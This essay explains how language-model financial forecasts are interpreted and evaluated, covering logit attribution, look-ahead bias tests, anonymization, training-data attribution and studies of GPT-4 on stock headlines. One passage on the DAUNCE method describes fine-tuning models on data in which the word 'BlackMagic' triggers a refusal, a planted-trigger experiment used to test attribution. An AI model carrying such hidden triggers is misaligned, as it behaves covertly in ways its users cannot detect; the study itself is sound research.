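# Explaining why language models predict well, and what closed models prevent

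## What counts as explaining a prediction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until those probabilities fit an enormous collection of writing. The finished program can answer questions, including questions about the future, such as whether a share will rise after an announcement, where inflation is heading, or whether a borrower will repay. Some of the answers are good enough to use. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) lists credit scoring, fraud detection, risk management and algorithmic trading among the jobs that financial institutions give to AI systems, including language models.

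The rules a model uses to get from a headline to a forecast come from training rather than from a programmer, and they are stored in its weights in a form that no one can simply read. Interpretability research tries to recover these rules, or at least to find out what a given output depended on. This matters to a fund that trades on the model's forecasts. If the model does well because its training text covered certain companies at length, it may do badly on a company that listed last month.

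### From a headline to a probability

A researcher might give a model the invented headline "Norvale Pumps cuts profit forecast but wins navy contract" and ask it to say in one word whether the news is good or bad for the share price.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Norvale" might become "Nor" and "vale". For each token it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, that training has fixed. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers, and the list at each token's position holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, because no layer replaces it. Each layer only adds to it, as the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language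 Models* (2026) shows:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions by adding a weighted mix of what is at earlier positions to the current one, so that the information at "contract" can include the fact that Norvale won it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this part as a set of pattern detectors, each of which adds its own list of numbers when its pattern appears. All the numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

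Attention reaches only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the answer comes from there. A final matrix converts the list at that position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.70, "bad" 0.28, and everything else the remaining 0.02. The log-odds of "good" against "bad" are ln(0.70 ÷ 0.28), or about 0.92. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the log-odds equal the score for "good" minus the score for "bad".

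That subtraction is useful because the scores are sums. Ferrando and colleagues write each one as a term for every attention head (a unit of attention; each layer has several), a term for every feed-forward block and a term for the original embedding. The 0.92 might break down into +1.30 from attention, −0.50 from the feed-forward blocks and +0.12 from the embedding. Most models rescale the list just before scoring it, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant. The terms also capture only direct contributions, but a head in layer 5 may matter mostly because a head in layer 20 uses its output.

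Finally, the software picks a token. It may pick the most likely one, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case this model would answer "good" about seven times in ten. For a longer answer, the software adds the chosen token to the input and runs the whole computation again. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, so their answer depends on that text as well as on the headline.

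### Measuring success

Predictive success here means accuracy, measured against a stated baseline, on outcomes that could not have been in the model's training text. The outcome therefore has to fall after the training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Otherwise a correct answer may reflect look-ahead bias, meaning that the training text already contained the outcome. Here are six invented companies, all with news on the same day after the cutoff.

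| Company | Probability of "good" | Share price next day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +2.0% |
| Norvale Pumps | 0.70 | +1.0% |
| C | 0.60 | −1.0% |
| D | 0.45 | +0.5% |
| E | 0.30 | −0.5% |
| F | 0.10 | −2.0% |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases the model classifies correctly. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets C and D wrong and the other four cases right, so its accuracy is 67%. Answering "good" every time would score 50%, which is the baseline to beat.

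*Hit rate* sometimes means the same thing, but in trading it often counts only the predictions someone acts on. A trader who ignored predictions between 0.35 and 0.65 would skip C and D and score four out of four.

The *area under the ROC curve* does not depend on choosing a cut-off. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of risers a model correctly flags against the share of fallers it wrongly flags, as the cut-off varies. The area under the curve equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen riser a higher probability than a randomly chosen faller. Three risers and three fallers make nine pairs, and the model orders eight of them correctly, so the area is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

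None of these measures reflects how far prices moved, but the return on a *long-short portfolio* does. Such a portfolio buys the shares a model ranks highest and sells short those it ranks lowest, profiting on the latter when they fall. Buying the top three earns an average of 0.67%, and shorting the bottom three earns another 0.67%, for 1.33% before trading costs. The *Sharpe ratio* divides a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. A portfolio that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.1% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6, provided that each day's return is unrelated to the next.

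### Four things "why" can mean

Someone who asks why a model predicts well may want to know which parts of the input mattered. For Norvale, these could be the profit forecast, the navy contract and the company's name. Attribution to inputs divides the prediction among them.

Explaining a prediction can also mean describing what the model computed between the input and the answer. For example, a head in a middle layer might carry information from the position of "Norvale" to the last position, where a feed-forward block raises the score for "good". This kind of explanation has to be about the network itself, but commercial products add hidden instructions, filters and sometimes web search. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nobody can tell from outside whether the network or one of these additions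 is responsible for a result.

Another way to explain a prediction is to identify the training texts that influenced it. For example, years of admiring coverage of Norvale may have biased the model's weights. The direct test is to remove a text, retrain the model and compare the results. This requires a full training run for every text tested, so researchers mostly use approximations.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate communities study inputs, internal components and training data with much the same techniques, and differ mainly in what they vary. Researchers in each community remove something and watch the output, calculate how sharply the output responds to tiny changes, or fit a simple linear model that approximates the complicated one.

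An explanation can also cover where a model succeeds, such as on large or small companies, or on plain or ambiguous news. Researchers can study this by comparing many cases, without examining the model's internals. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes this approach outside finance. Its method uses 18 rubrics to rate what each test item demands, for instance in knowledge or reasoning, and builds an ability profile for each model. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, the ratings predicted success on individual items better than predictors built from text embeddings or by fine-tuning (further training on examples), especially on unfamiliar tasks. A user can consult such a profile to decide when to rely on a model, but it doesn't explain what the model does internally.

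### One prediction and thousands

A complete account of the Norvale answer would not explain the model's record, because it would not show where the money came from. In the six-company portfolio, A and F account for all of the 1.33%, while the gains and losses on the other four cancel out.

Chance makes it even harder to explain a single correct prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of share prices on 52% of 10,000 calls. Coin-tossing would get about 5,000 right, give or take 50, so the extra 200 are very unlikely to be luck, although the true margin of error is wider because shares tend to move together. But inspecting a single correct call can't show whether it is one of the extra 200 or one of the 5,000 expected by chance. On 1,000 calls, the same 52% would be weak evidence of any skill, and there might be nothing to explain.

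A prediction's success also depends on the world. The model's weights can explain why it answers "good" to news of navy contracts, but the answer is right only if such contracts tend to lift share prices. An explanation of a track record therefore has to show that the model relies on a certain cue across many cases and that the cue correlates with the outcome in those cases. That correlation can break down even if the model doesn't change.

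### Correlation, intervention and faithfulness

Suppose that, across a thousand headlines, the model gives "good" a higher probability whenever the word "contract" appears. Headlines about contracts also tend to name big, well-known firms, so the pattern does not show whether the model relies on the contract or the name. Changing the input is more informative. In an invented example, cutting "but wins navy contract" from the Norvale headline lowers the probability of "good" from 0.70 to 0.62. Restoring the phrase and replacing "Norvale Pumps" with "a manufacturer" lowers it from 0.70 to 0.35, so the name affects this prediction more than the contract does.

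If removing a token leaves the probability unchanged, I would be wary of concluding that the token had no influence. Ferrando and colleagues describe this kind of test and that conclusion, which is its natural reading.

If a headline contains two cues that are each enough to produce "good", deleting either one doesn't change the output, even though both matter. Zhang and colleagues note that single deletions miss such interactions. Deleting words may also leave a headline unlike anything in the training text, so that the output changes because the input is unusual.

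The same caution applies inside the model. Tatsat and Shater distinguish observation, which identifies components that correlate with a prediction, from intervention, which changes a component and measures the effect. Observation may show that the activations encode a company's industry even though no later layer uses that information. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict standard from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities within the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield predictions that a test could refute.

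Suppose the researcher then asks the model for its reasons, and it replies that the navy contract secures years of revenue and outweighs the weaker forecast. This explanation is *plausible*, because an analyst would find it sensible. A *faithful* explanation would match what produced the prediction, and the deletions suggest that this one does not. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can get the answer wrong and still give a faithful account of how it got there.

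Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning to check an explanation against it, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results of these tests can vary between tasks and models. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict their behaviour.

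Researchers also disagree about how closely an explanation must match the model. A rule such as "answer 'good' for any well-known company" might reproduce nearly all of a model's outputs even though the model produces them in a quite different way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and reserves explanatory faithfulness for accounts whose steps match the model's internal ones. The stricter notion presupposes that the network contains a structure for an explanation to match. The simple rule may be enough to predict a model's outputs on familiar kinds of news, but there is less reason to trust it on unfamiliar kinds, because two procedures that agree on old cases can give different answers on new ones.

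### What each level of access permits

Which of these tests researchers can run depends on how much access the developer gives them. People can use a closed model only through a company's website or programming interface, but they can download, run and inspect an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access more finely, into black-box (inputs and outputs only), intermediate gray-box, white-box (weights and all activations) and "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts token probabilities and limited access to activations in the gray-box category.

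Token probabilities have become harder to get from the leading companies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same restriction for that earlier model. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the version of Claude's interface that accepts OpenAI-style requests ignores requests for token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer using the name J_Kvt asked why token probabilities had vanished and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them.

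The probability a model states in words is a poor replacement for the one it computes, since Michaelov and colleagues find no guaranteed relationship between the two. They also judge closed models insufficient for any study of internal mechanisms, and open weights sufficient for only some, because others also require the training data. In the table, each level includes the methods of the levels above it.

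| Access | Example | What the researcher gets | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | ChatGPT in a browser | Answers, one conversation at a time | Reading the model's own explanation; changing a few inputs by hand |
| Interface returning text | GPT-6 Astra | Answers to thousands of scripted requests | Measuring accuracy by kind of case; deleting or swapping inputs at scale; estimating probabilities by repeating a question |
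| Interface returning token probabilities | GPT-6 Luna with reasoning effort at "none" | Probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Calculating log-odds when both answers are listed; measuring small shifts after a change of input |
| Open weights | Gemma | All token probabilities, activations and weights | Probes, which read properties from activations; sparse autoencoders, which split activations into nameable features; steering, which raises or lowers a feature; attribution to components |
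| Open weights with training data | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM | The training texts, training code and saved intermediate versions | Searching the texts for the outcome; attribution to training texts; retraining without chosen texts |

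## Checking whether the model remembers the outcome

Suppose a researcher takes a headline about a company from March 2015 and asks a current model whether it was good or bad for the share price. The model's training text probably contains the headline, the next day's market report and years of later articles about the company. If the model answers correctly because of those later texts, it has not forecast anything, and there is little point in studying which words of the headline mattered. Researchers need to rule out memory before they study inputs or internal states.

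A model can have look-ahead bias without word-for-word recall. If its training text describes the collapse of air travel in 2020, it may lean towards "bad" on every airline headline from that February, even if it has stored no share prices. Telling the model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent this. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who gave an early account of the problem in finance, discuss the limits of such prompts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites later experiments in which models often reproduced past economic values almost exactly, even when told to respect a historical date.

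### Testing after the training cutoff

The simplest test uses only outcomes that fall after the training cutoff, even if the news is older. In one task, Gao and colleagues use Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, to predict a company's capital expenditure two quarters ahead from its earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors. A call from the third quarter of 2023 qualifies because the spending to be predicted took place in the first quarter of 2024.

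The main drawback of testing only on events after a model's training cutoff is the smaller sample. Gao and colleagues had 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 but only 7,568 from 2024, and a single year covers a narrow range of market conditions. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or may apply to the main training run but not to later fine-tuning. A product with web search can look up past outcomes regardless of its cutoff.

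A drop in a model's performance after its training cutoff may reflect look-ahead bias, but it may also reflect a change in the market. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites such a drop from a benchmark by Benhenda (2026). Models earned returns of over 44% in periods that their training text covered, and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek earned about 22 percentage points less after its cutoff. The comparison can even point the wrong way. In Gao and colleagues' data, a one-step improvement in Llama's verdict, say from "neutral" to "good", went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher after it, an increase that memory can't explain.

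### Asking for the outcome without the news

A more direct check is to ask about the outcome and withhold the news. Gao and colleagues gave Llama a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the closing price went up or down that day. The model had to answer in one word: "up", "down" or "unknown". They then read off the probability of each answer and defined what they call lookahead propensity, or LAP:

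LAP = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

A LAP near 1 means the model predicts a definite direction. Since the prompt contains no news, that prediction must come from training.

The most striking case is Kodak, which announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients on July 28, 2020. The next day, its shares rose by roughly 318% at one point. Given only the company and the date of July 29, Llama assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher had shown it the loan headline, it could have answered "good" from the name and date alone.

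Average LAP for share prices peaked at about 0.88 in 2020 and fell sharply after the cutoff. None of the 7,806 queries about 2024 had a LAP above 0.0001, so the measure depends on what was in the training text.

A high LAP doesn't mean that the answer is right. About 23% of the pre-cutoff cases had a LAP of at least 0.95, and few of them can have been as memorable as Kodak. Gao and colleagues compared the recalled direction with actual returns. Complete certainty of "up" went with a next-day return only about 0.5 percentage points higher than complete certainty of "down", while their figures imply that daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Reliable recall would have produced a gap of several points. Most of the confident answers must have been guesses, though some came from real memory.

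The query can also miss an outcome the model remembers, because a model may answer "unknown" when given only a date but recall the outcome when a headline supplies more cues. The method also needs token probabilities. Gao and colleagues say the major closed providers make these available, but that is no longer true of GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3.X models.

### Testing whether memory enters the forecast

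A model may have memorized an outcome without using it when it judges a headline. Gao and colleagues therefore ask whether forecasts track outcomes more closely where recall is likelier. They start from a simple model of contamination:

forecast = what the news justifies + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the news. L measures how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ measures how much memorized material affects its forecasts. Both range from 0 to 1. If either is zero, memorization doesn't affect the forecast. Otherwise, it multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)². With γ at 0.5 and L at 0.8, the error is 36% of what it would be without memorization, so the model looks much more accurate on past data than it will be on new data.

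Nobody can observe the surprise separately, so the test itself is a regression in which LAP stands in for L:

next-day return = company effect + day effect + a × forecast + b × LAP + c × (forecast × LAP) + error

The forecast is +1 for "good", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "bad". The company and day effects account for differences in average returns between companies and between days. The coefficient a is the forecast's effect when LAP is 0, and a + c is its effect when LAP is 1. A positive c therefore means the forecast works better when the model is more likely to recall the outcome.

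The headlines came from Bloomberg and covered 1,587 US-listed companies before the cutoff. A matching regression used the earnings calls of 3,920 companies, with capital expenditure as a percentage of assets as the outcome. In the table, t is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Headlines and next-day returns | Earnings calls and capital expenditure |
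|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of the forecast alone | 0.21 points (t = 12.18) | 0.55 points (t = 16.69) |
| c, the extra effect where LAP is 1 | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Cases after the cutoff | 7,568 | 6,744 |
| Effect of the forecast alone, after the cutoff | 0.44 points (t = 6.47) | 0.23 points (t = 3.44) |
| c after the cutoff | not significant (t = 1.06) | not significant (t = 1.35) |

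For headlines, the forecast's effect rises from 0.14 percentage points where LAP is 0 to 0.30 where it is 1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that memory supplies about a third of the average effect of 0.21. Gao and colleagues also added confidence in the forecast to the regression, since it can be another sign of recall, but c barely moved, so confidence does not account for the pattern. In both tasks, the forecasts still predicted outcomes after the cutoff. A discussant at an Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research conference concluded from this that researchers should separate real predictability from look-ahead bias (ABFER, *Discussion*, 2026).

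The face-value reading may overstate the role of memory. LAP was highest in 2020, a year of large price swings. If news moved prices more that year, c would be positive even without recall, because the day effects adjust for each day's average return but not for how strongly prices respond to news. The post-cutoff result doesn't rule this out, because LAP hardly varies after the cutoff. With so little variation from which to estimate c, an insignificant result was likely whether or not recall caused the earlier effect. Comparing cases with similar volatility but different LAP would be more informative.

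An insignificant c also wouldn't show that a model is uncontaminated. The proof behind the test assumes that the slope of outcomes on forecasts never falls as LAP rises, but the contamination equation doesn't guarantee this. If the news accounts for a hundredth as much variance as the surprise, which is plausible for daily returns, the slope is 1 with no contamination, about 5.5 when γL is 0.09, and about 2 when it is 0.5. It returns to 1 when γL is 1, because a forecast that has absorbed the whole surprise equals the outcome. A heavily contaminated model could therefore pass the test. Gao and colleagues note that a researcher can check the assumption by estimating the slope within each band of LAP.

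### Detecting texts from the training set

Until recently the same team measured LAP differently. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), the version on the programme of a conference in May, estimates the probability that the prompt itself appeared in the training text. Researchers call this membership inference. Most methods use the probabilities the model assigns to a text's tokens, assuming that a text from the training set will be unusually predictable to the model.

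If such scores worked, a fund could discard contaminated forecasts before trading on them. Roy and colleagues built such a filter and found that it didn't help. They scored 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies, dated from January 2019 to June 2024, on seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The models had different cutoffs, so for many dates some had seen text from the period in training and others had not. The raw scores seemed to separate the two groups, with areas under the ROC curve of up to 0.99. But some models produce higher scores on every text. After adjusting for each model's usual level, the researchers got areas between 0.487 and 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

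None of the filters improved risk-adjusted returns once trading costs were included for every strategy. Leaving out the weakest of the seven models helped more than any filter did.

This reverses the first version of the paper, from March 2026, which reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filtered portfolio. Roy and colleagues had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. They had also annualized returns from dates about 21 days apart as if the dates were consecutive, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of roughly 4.5 (about the square root of 21). For the new result, they estimate that they would need about 862 trading days to detect a difference of the size they observed, and they had 277. All seven models are tiny by current standards and may memorize less than large ones.

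### Removing names and dates

Researchers can also disguise the text, replacing "Norvale Pumps" with "FIRM_1" and the date with a placeholder, in the hope that the model will have to judge the news on its content. The disguise may fail, because models can often work out the company from the remaining details. It can also remove information that an honest forecaster would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 people. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest good cost control at a profitable technology company. Once the names and numbers are removed, the two announcements look the same.

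To measure the loss from anonymizing transcripts, Wu and colleagues used earnings calls from after the training cutoff, which the model could not remember. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, how likely S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating. Scores from the original transcripts predicted downgrades over the next twelve months better than scores from anonymized ones. In a regression with both scores, the anonymized score added no significant predictive power. The larger GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini gave broadly similar results. Anonymized text was also worse for predicting share returns, volatility, capital expenditure and sales growth.

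Their account of the loss is a short equation, in which both scores have the same scale and ρ is the correlation between them:

anonymized score = ρ × original score + distortion

If the original score already contains all the relevant information in the anonymized one, anonymizing multiplies the estimated effect by ρ, the correlation between the two scores, and the explained share of variance by ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, the effect shrinks by 20% and the explained share of variance by 36%.

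Wu and colleagues then put back one type of detail at a time. Numbers, and the names of companies and people, restored much more of the signal than places did. They also had the model rate ten credit-risk factors and quote a passage to support each rating. About 41% of the loss arose because the model dropped a reason or cited a different passage, and the rest because it cited the same passage but gave a different rating. This split depends on the passages the model chose to quote, which may not be the ones that drove its scores.

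Some researchers treat the drop in accuracy after anonymization as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. That bound may be far too high, because Wu and colleagues found a drop where there could be no such bias. It may also be too low if the model still recognizes the company, because the anonymized score is then contaminated too. In the downgrade task, Wu and colleagues found little sign of look-ahead bias in any version of the text, because the scores predicted no better in the year before the cutoff than after it.

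### Models with a date limit

Sarkar and Vafa favour the more thorough solution of using models whose training text ends before the period under study. To test forecasts for 2015, a researcher would use a model trained only on text from before 2015. Several teams have built such models. One of the larger ones that Gao and colleagues mention has 4 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of text selected by date. Training is expensive, so date-limited models remain far smaller than commercial ones. They also depend on accurate dates, because a web page from 2012 that its owner updated in 2016 can add later information to the training text.

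Date-limited models allow a fairly direct estimate of how much look-ahead bias matters. Roy and colleagues describe a study in which He and others traded on financial news using date-limited models and a much larger conventional model. The Sharpe ratios were comparable, and He and others concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. But Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2023) concludes that look-ahead bias may account for a considerable share of commercial models' apparent predictive power in accounting and finance. Both may be right, since how much a model remembers depends on the task. In Gao and colleagues' data, 23% of the share-price queries had a LAP of at least 0.95, compared with 0.6% of the queries about capital expenditure.

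A good result from a date-limited model shows that a model can perform that well without remembering the outcome, but a commercial model with the same score may still have relied on memory.

### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Live forecasting removes any doubt about whether the outcome came after the model's training cutoff, because the researcher records the forecast before the event and scores it afterwards. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best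 bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

Memory of the outcomes cannot explain these results, but the results don't show what does. A bot can combine a language model with news searches, several rounds of prompting and an average over many answers, and its score doesn't reveal which part made its forecasts accurate. It might do well because it finds the right article quickly, estimates accurately how often such events happen, or weighs conflicting evidence well. Combining ten bots also cancels some of their errors. A tie with professional forecasters doesn't imply that the same systems could predict tomorrow's share prices, because today's prices already reflect much of the public news.

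Live tests are also slow. Wilson's results for questions that opened in May came out in December. A fund that wants to test a new model on annual earnings may have to wait a year or more, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Tracing a forecast to training texts

The recall query can suggest that Llama had memorized Kodak's jump, but not which articles it learned this from. Training-data attribution tries to identify them. The standard approach approximates what would happen to a prediction if one training text counted for slightly more or less:

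influence of text i on prediction j = (1/n) × gᵢ × H⁻¹ × gⱼ

Here n is the number of training texts. Each g is the gradient for one text, a list of how much the model's error on that text would change with a small change in each weight. H describes how the error curves as the weights change together. Roughly, a training text has a large influence on a prediction if the model's error on each depends on the same weights. The calculation requires the weights and the training texts. It also takes a lot of computing, because H has a row and a column for each of the model's billions of weights.

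In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate influence without calculating H. They fine-tune many slightly different copies of a model on random subsets of the training data and record each copy's error on every training text and on the prediction of interest. If the copies with lower error on a training text also tend to have lower error on the prediction, that text gets a high influence score. To test the scores, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 mathematics examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced accuracy more than removing those chosen by LoGra, a competing method.

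The approach works without access to weights if the developer lets customers fine-tune a model and returns token probabilities or errors. Pan and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, each on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 500 contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. When a new question with that word produced a refusal, the highest-scoring examples consistently included some of the 500. Pan and colleagues showed this for only a few queries, and a text search for "BlackMagic" would have found the same examples.

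The bigger problem for look-ahead bias is that the method covers only the data the customer supplies for fine-tuning. A closed model would have learned about the 2015 market from reports in its original training text, which its developer generally doesn't disclose. When the training text is public, as OLMo's is, a researcher can search it for articles that report the outcome and then use attribution to find out whether they influenced the prediction.

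### The withdrawn study of GPT-4 and company accounts

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, combined several of these checks. They gave GPT-4 Turbo companies' balance sheets and income statements and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. They removed company names, replaced years with labels such as "t" and put all the accounts into one format. They reported 60% accuracy when the prompt took the model through an analyst's usual steps. Analysts' forecasts made in the month after the accounts came out were 53% accurate, and assuming that last year's change would continue gave 49%. A neural network built for the task also reached about 60%.

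Kim and colleagues argued that GPT-4's predictions did not come from memory. GPT-4 could not guess the company or the year from the accounts. It did about as well on earnings for 2023, which fell outside its training window. It was also not unusually accurate during the financial crisis or the pandemic, when remembering the outcome should have helped most. They attributed its accuracy to the analysis it wrote, because a separate neural network given only this analysis, converted into numbers, predicted the direction of earnings with 59% accuracy.

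The 2023 test is the strongest of these arguments, though the sample was small. The last argument doesn't distinguish insight from memory, since a model that recalled a bad year would probably also write a negative analysis of the accounts. Attention to narrative also may not explain accuracy in general. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT's attention to narrative did not always go with more accurate forecasts after earnings announcements.

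Kim and colleagues withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv in February 2025. They explained in the withdrawal notice that a co-author had found inconsistencies in the data and analyses while trying to replicate earlier work, and that they were reviewing the findings. They described the withdrawal as temporary but gave no date for a new version and didn't specify the inconsistencies. At their request, SUERF also withdrew for revision its October 2024 policy brief presenting the findings, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, which it expects to repost. For now, neither the 60% figure nor the claim that memory played no part in it can count as evidence.

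In October 2025, the same researchers withdrew another paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), after a co-author could not replicate its key results. That paper is about ChatGPT's summaries of company reports, and the failed replication does not explain what went wrong in the study of accounts.

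## What the outputs reveal about where the model succeeds

Once researchers have ruled out that a model memorized the outcomes, its forecasts are the easiest evidence to get. Researchers can sort thousands of forecasts by type of news, by company or by the probability the model gave each answer, to find where it does well.

### GPT-4's record on stock-market headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. Its October 2025 version covers 4,123 US stocks and about 159,000 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. It uses a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of September 2021, which newer models have long since overtaken. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model had to answer "YES", "NO" or "UNKNOWN" and add a sentence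 of explanation.

One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned a big share buyback. A commercial sentiment score for the headline was positive for Humana. GPT-4's answer was "NO", with the explanation that Humana's shares could lose the premium that investors expect in a takeover.

Each day, Lopez-Lira and Tang bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. For overnight headlines, 82% of the total, they split the return into the *initial reaction*, from the previous day's close to the next opening, and the *drift*, from that opening to the close. A trader can't earn the initial reaction without seeing the news early, because the opening price already reflects the headline.

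| Overnight news | Initial reaction | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 93.3% | 58.1% |
| Average daily return | 3.06% | 0.34% |
| Part from shares bought | 1.27% | 0.08% |
| Part from shares sold short | 1.79% | 0.26% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio, before costs | not tradable | 2.97 |

The 93.3% is a share of days, not of headlines. On an average day the portfolio held 69 shares bought and 20 sold short, which let many individual errors cancel out. If each call had a 60% chance of being right, all shares moved by the same amount and the errors were unrelated, the portfolio would still gain on about 95% of days. A daily hit rate above 90% can therefore occur with modest accuracy on single headlines.

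The drift is so small that trading costs matter a great deal. Without costs, the strategy returned about 700% over the period. With a cost of 0.1% for each purchase and sale, it returned a little over 100%, and at 0.2% it was unprofitable. The drift was much stronger in small companies. A one-step improvement in GPT-4's verdict was associated with an extra 0.49 percentage points of drift for the smallest companies and 0.09 for the rest. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4's verdicts matched the initial reaction for companies of all sizes, so they attribute this difference to the market, where small companies' share prices take longer to adjust to news.

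The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that it fell because investors had begun to use language models themselves, though they call the evidence suggestive. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because the largest fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched only in November 2022. The first figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 2, because it covers only one quarter.

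### Which kinds of news GPT-4 read well

To find out where GPT-4 did best, Lopez-Lira and Tang grouped the headlines by similarity and multiplied each verdict (+1 or −1) by the return that followed. They left out headlines that GPT-4 had labeled "UNKNOWN". Their data also allow a comparison they don't make, with a baseline model that answers "good" to every headline and so earns the average return on each type of news.

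| Type of overnight news | GPT-4, initial reaction | Always "good", initial reaction | GPT-4, drift | Always "good", drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue | 3.37% | −0.26% | −0.05% | 0.04% |
| Clinical trials | 3.09% | 2.03% | −0.11% | −0.16% |
| Strategic partnerships | 0.93% | 0.76% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Share dealing by insiders | 0.71% | 0.59% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Dividends | 0.46% | 0.38% | 0.22% | 0.19% |
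| Healthcare conferences | 1.04% | 0.76% | 0.34% | 0.21% |
| All types | 1.30% | 0.41% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

GPT-4 added the most on earnings news, where good and bad news are both common. Almost all of that gain came before the market opened, and the drift afterward was indistinguishable from zero. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the market absorbs earnings news and trial results at once, but underreacts to insider dealing, dividends and healthcare conferences, where drift was significant.

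The baseline weakens this conclusion for dividends. Shares rose by 0.19% after the average dividend headline, so GPT-4's verdicts added only 0.03 percentage points. They added about 0.13 points each for insider dealing and healthcare conferences, which is better evidence that GPT-4 had found information not yet reflected in the opening price. Trading on its 701 verdicts about class-action lawsuits earned no significant return.

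### Does size bring financial reasoning?

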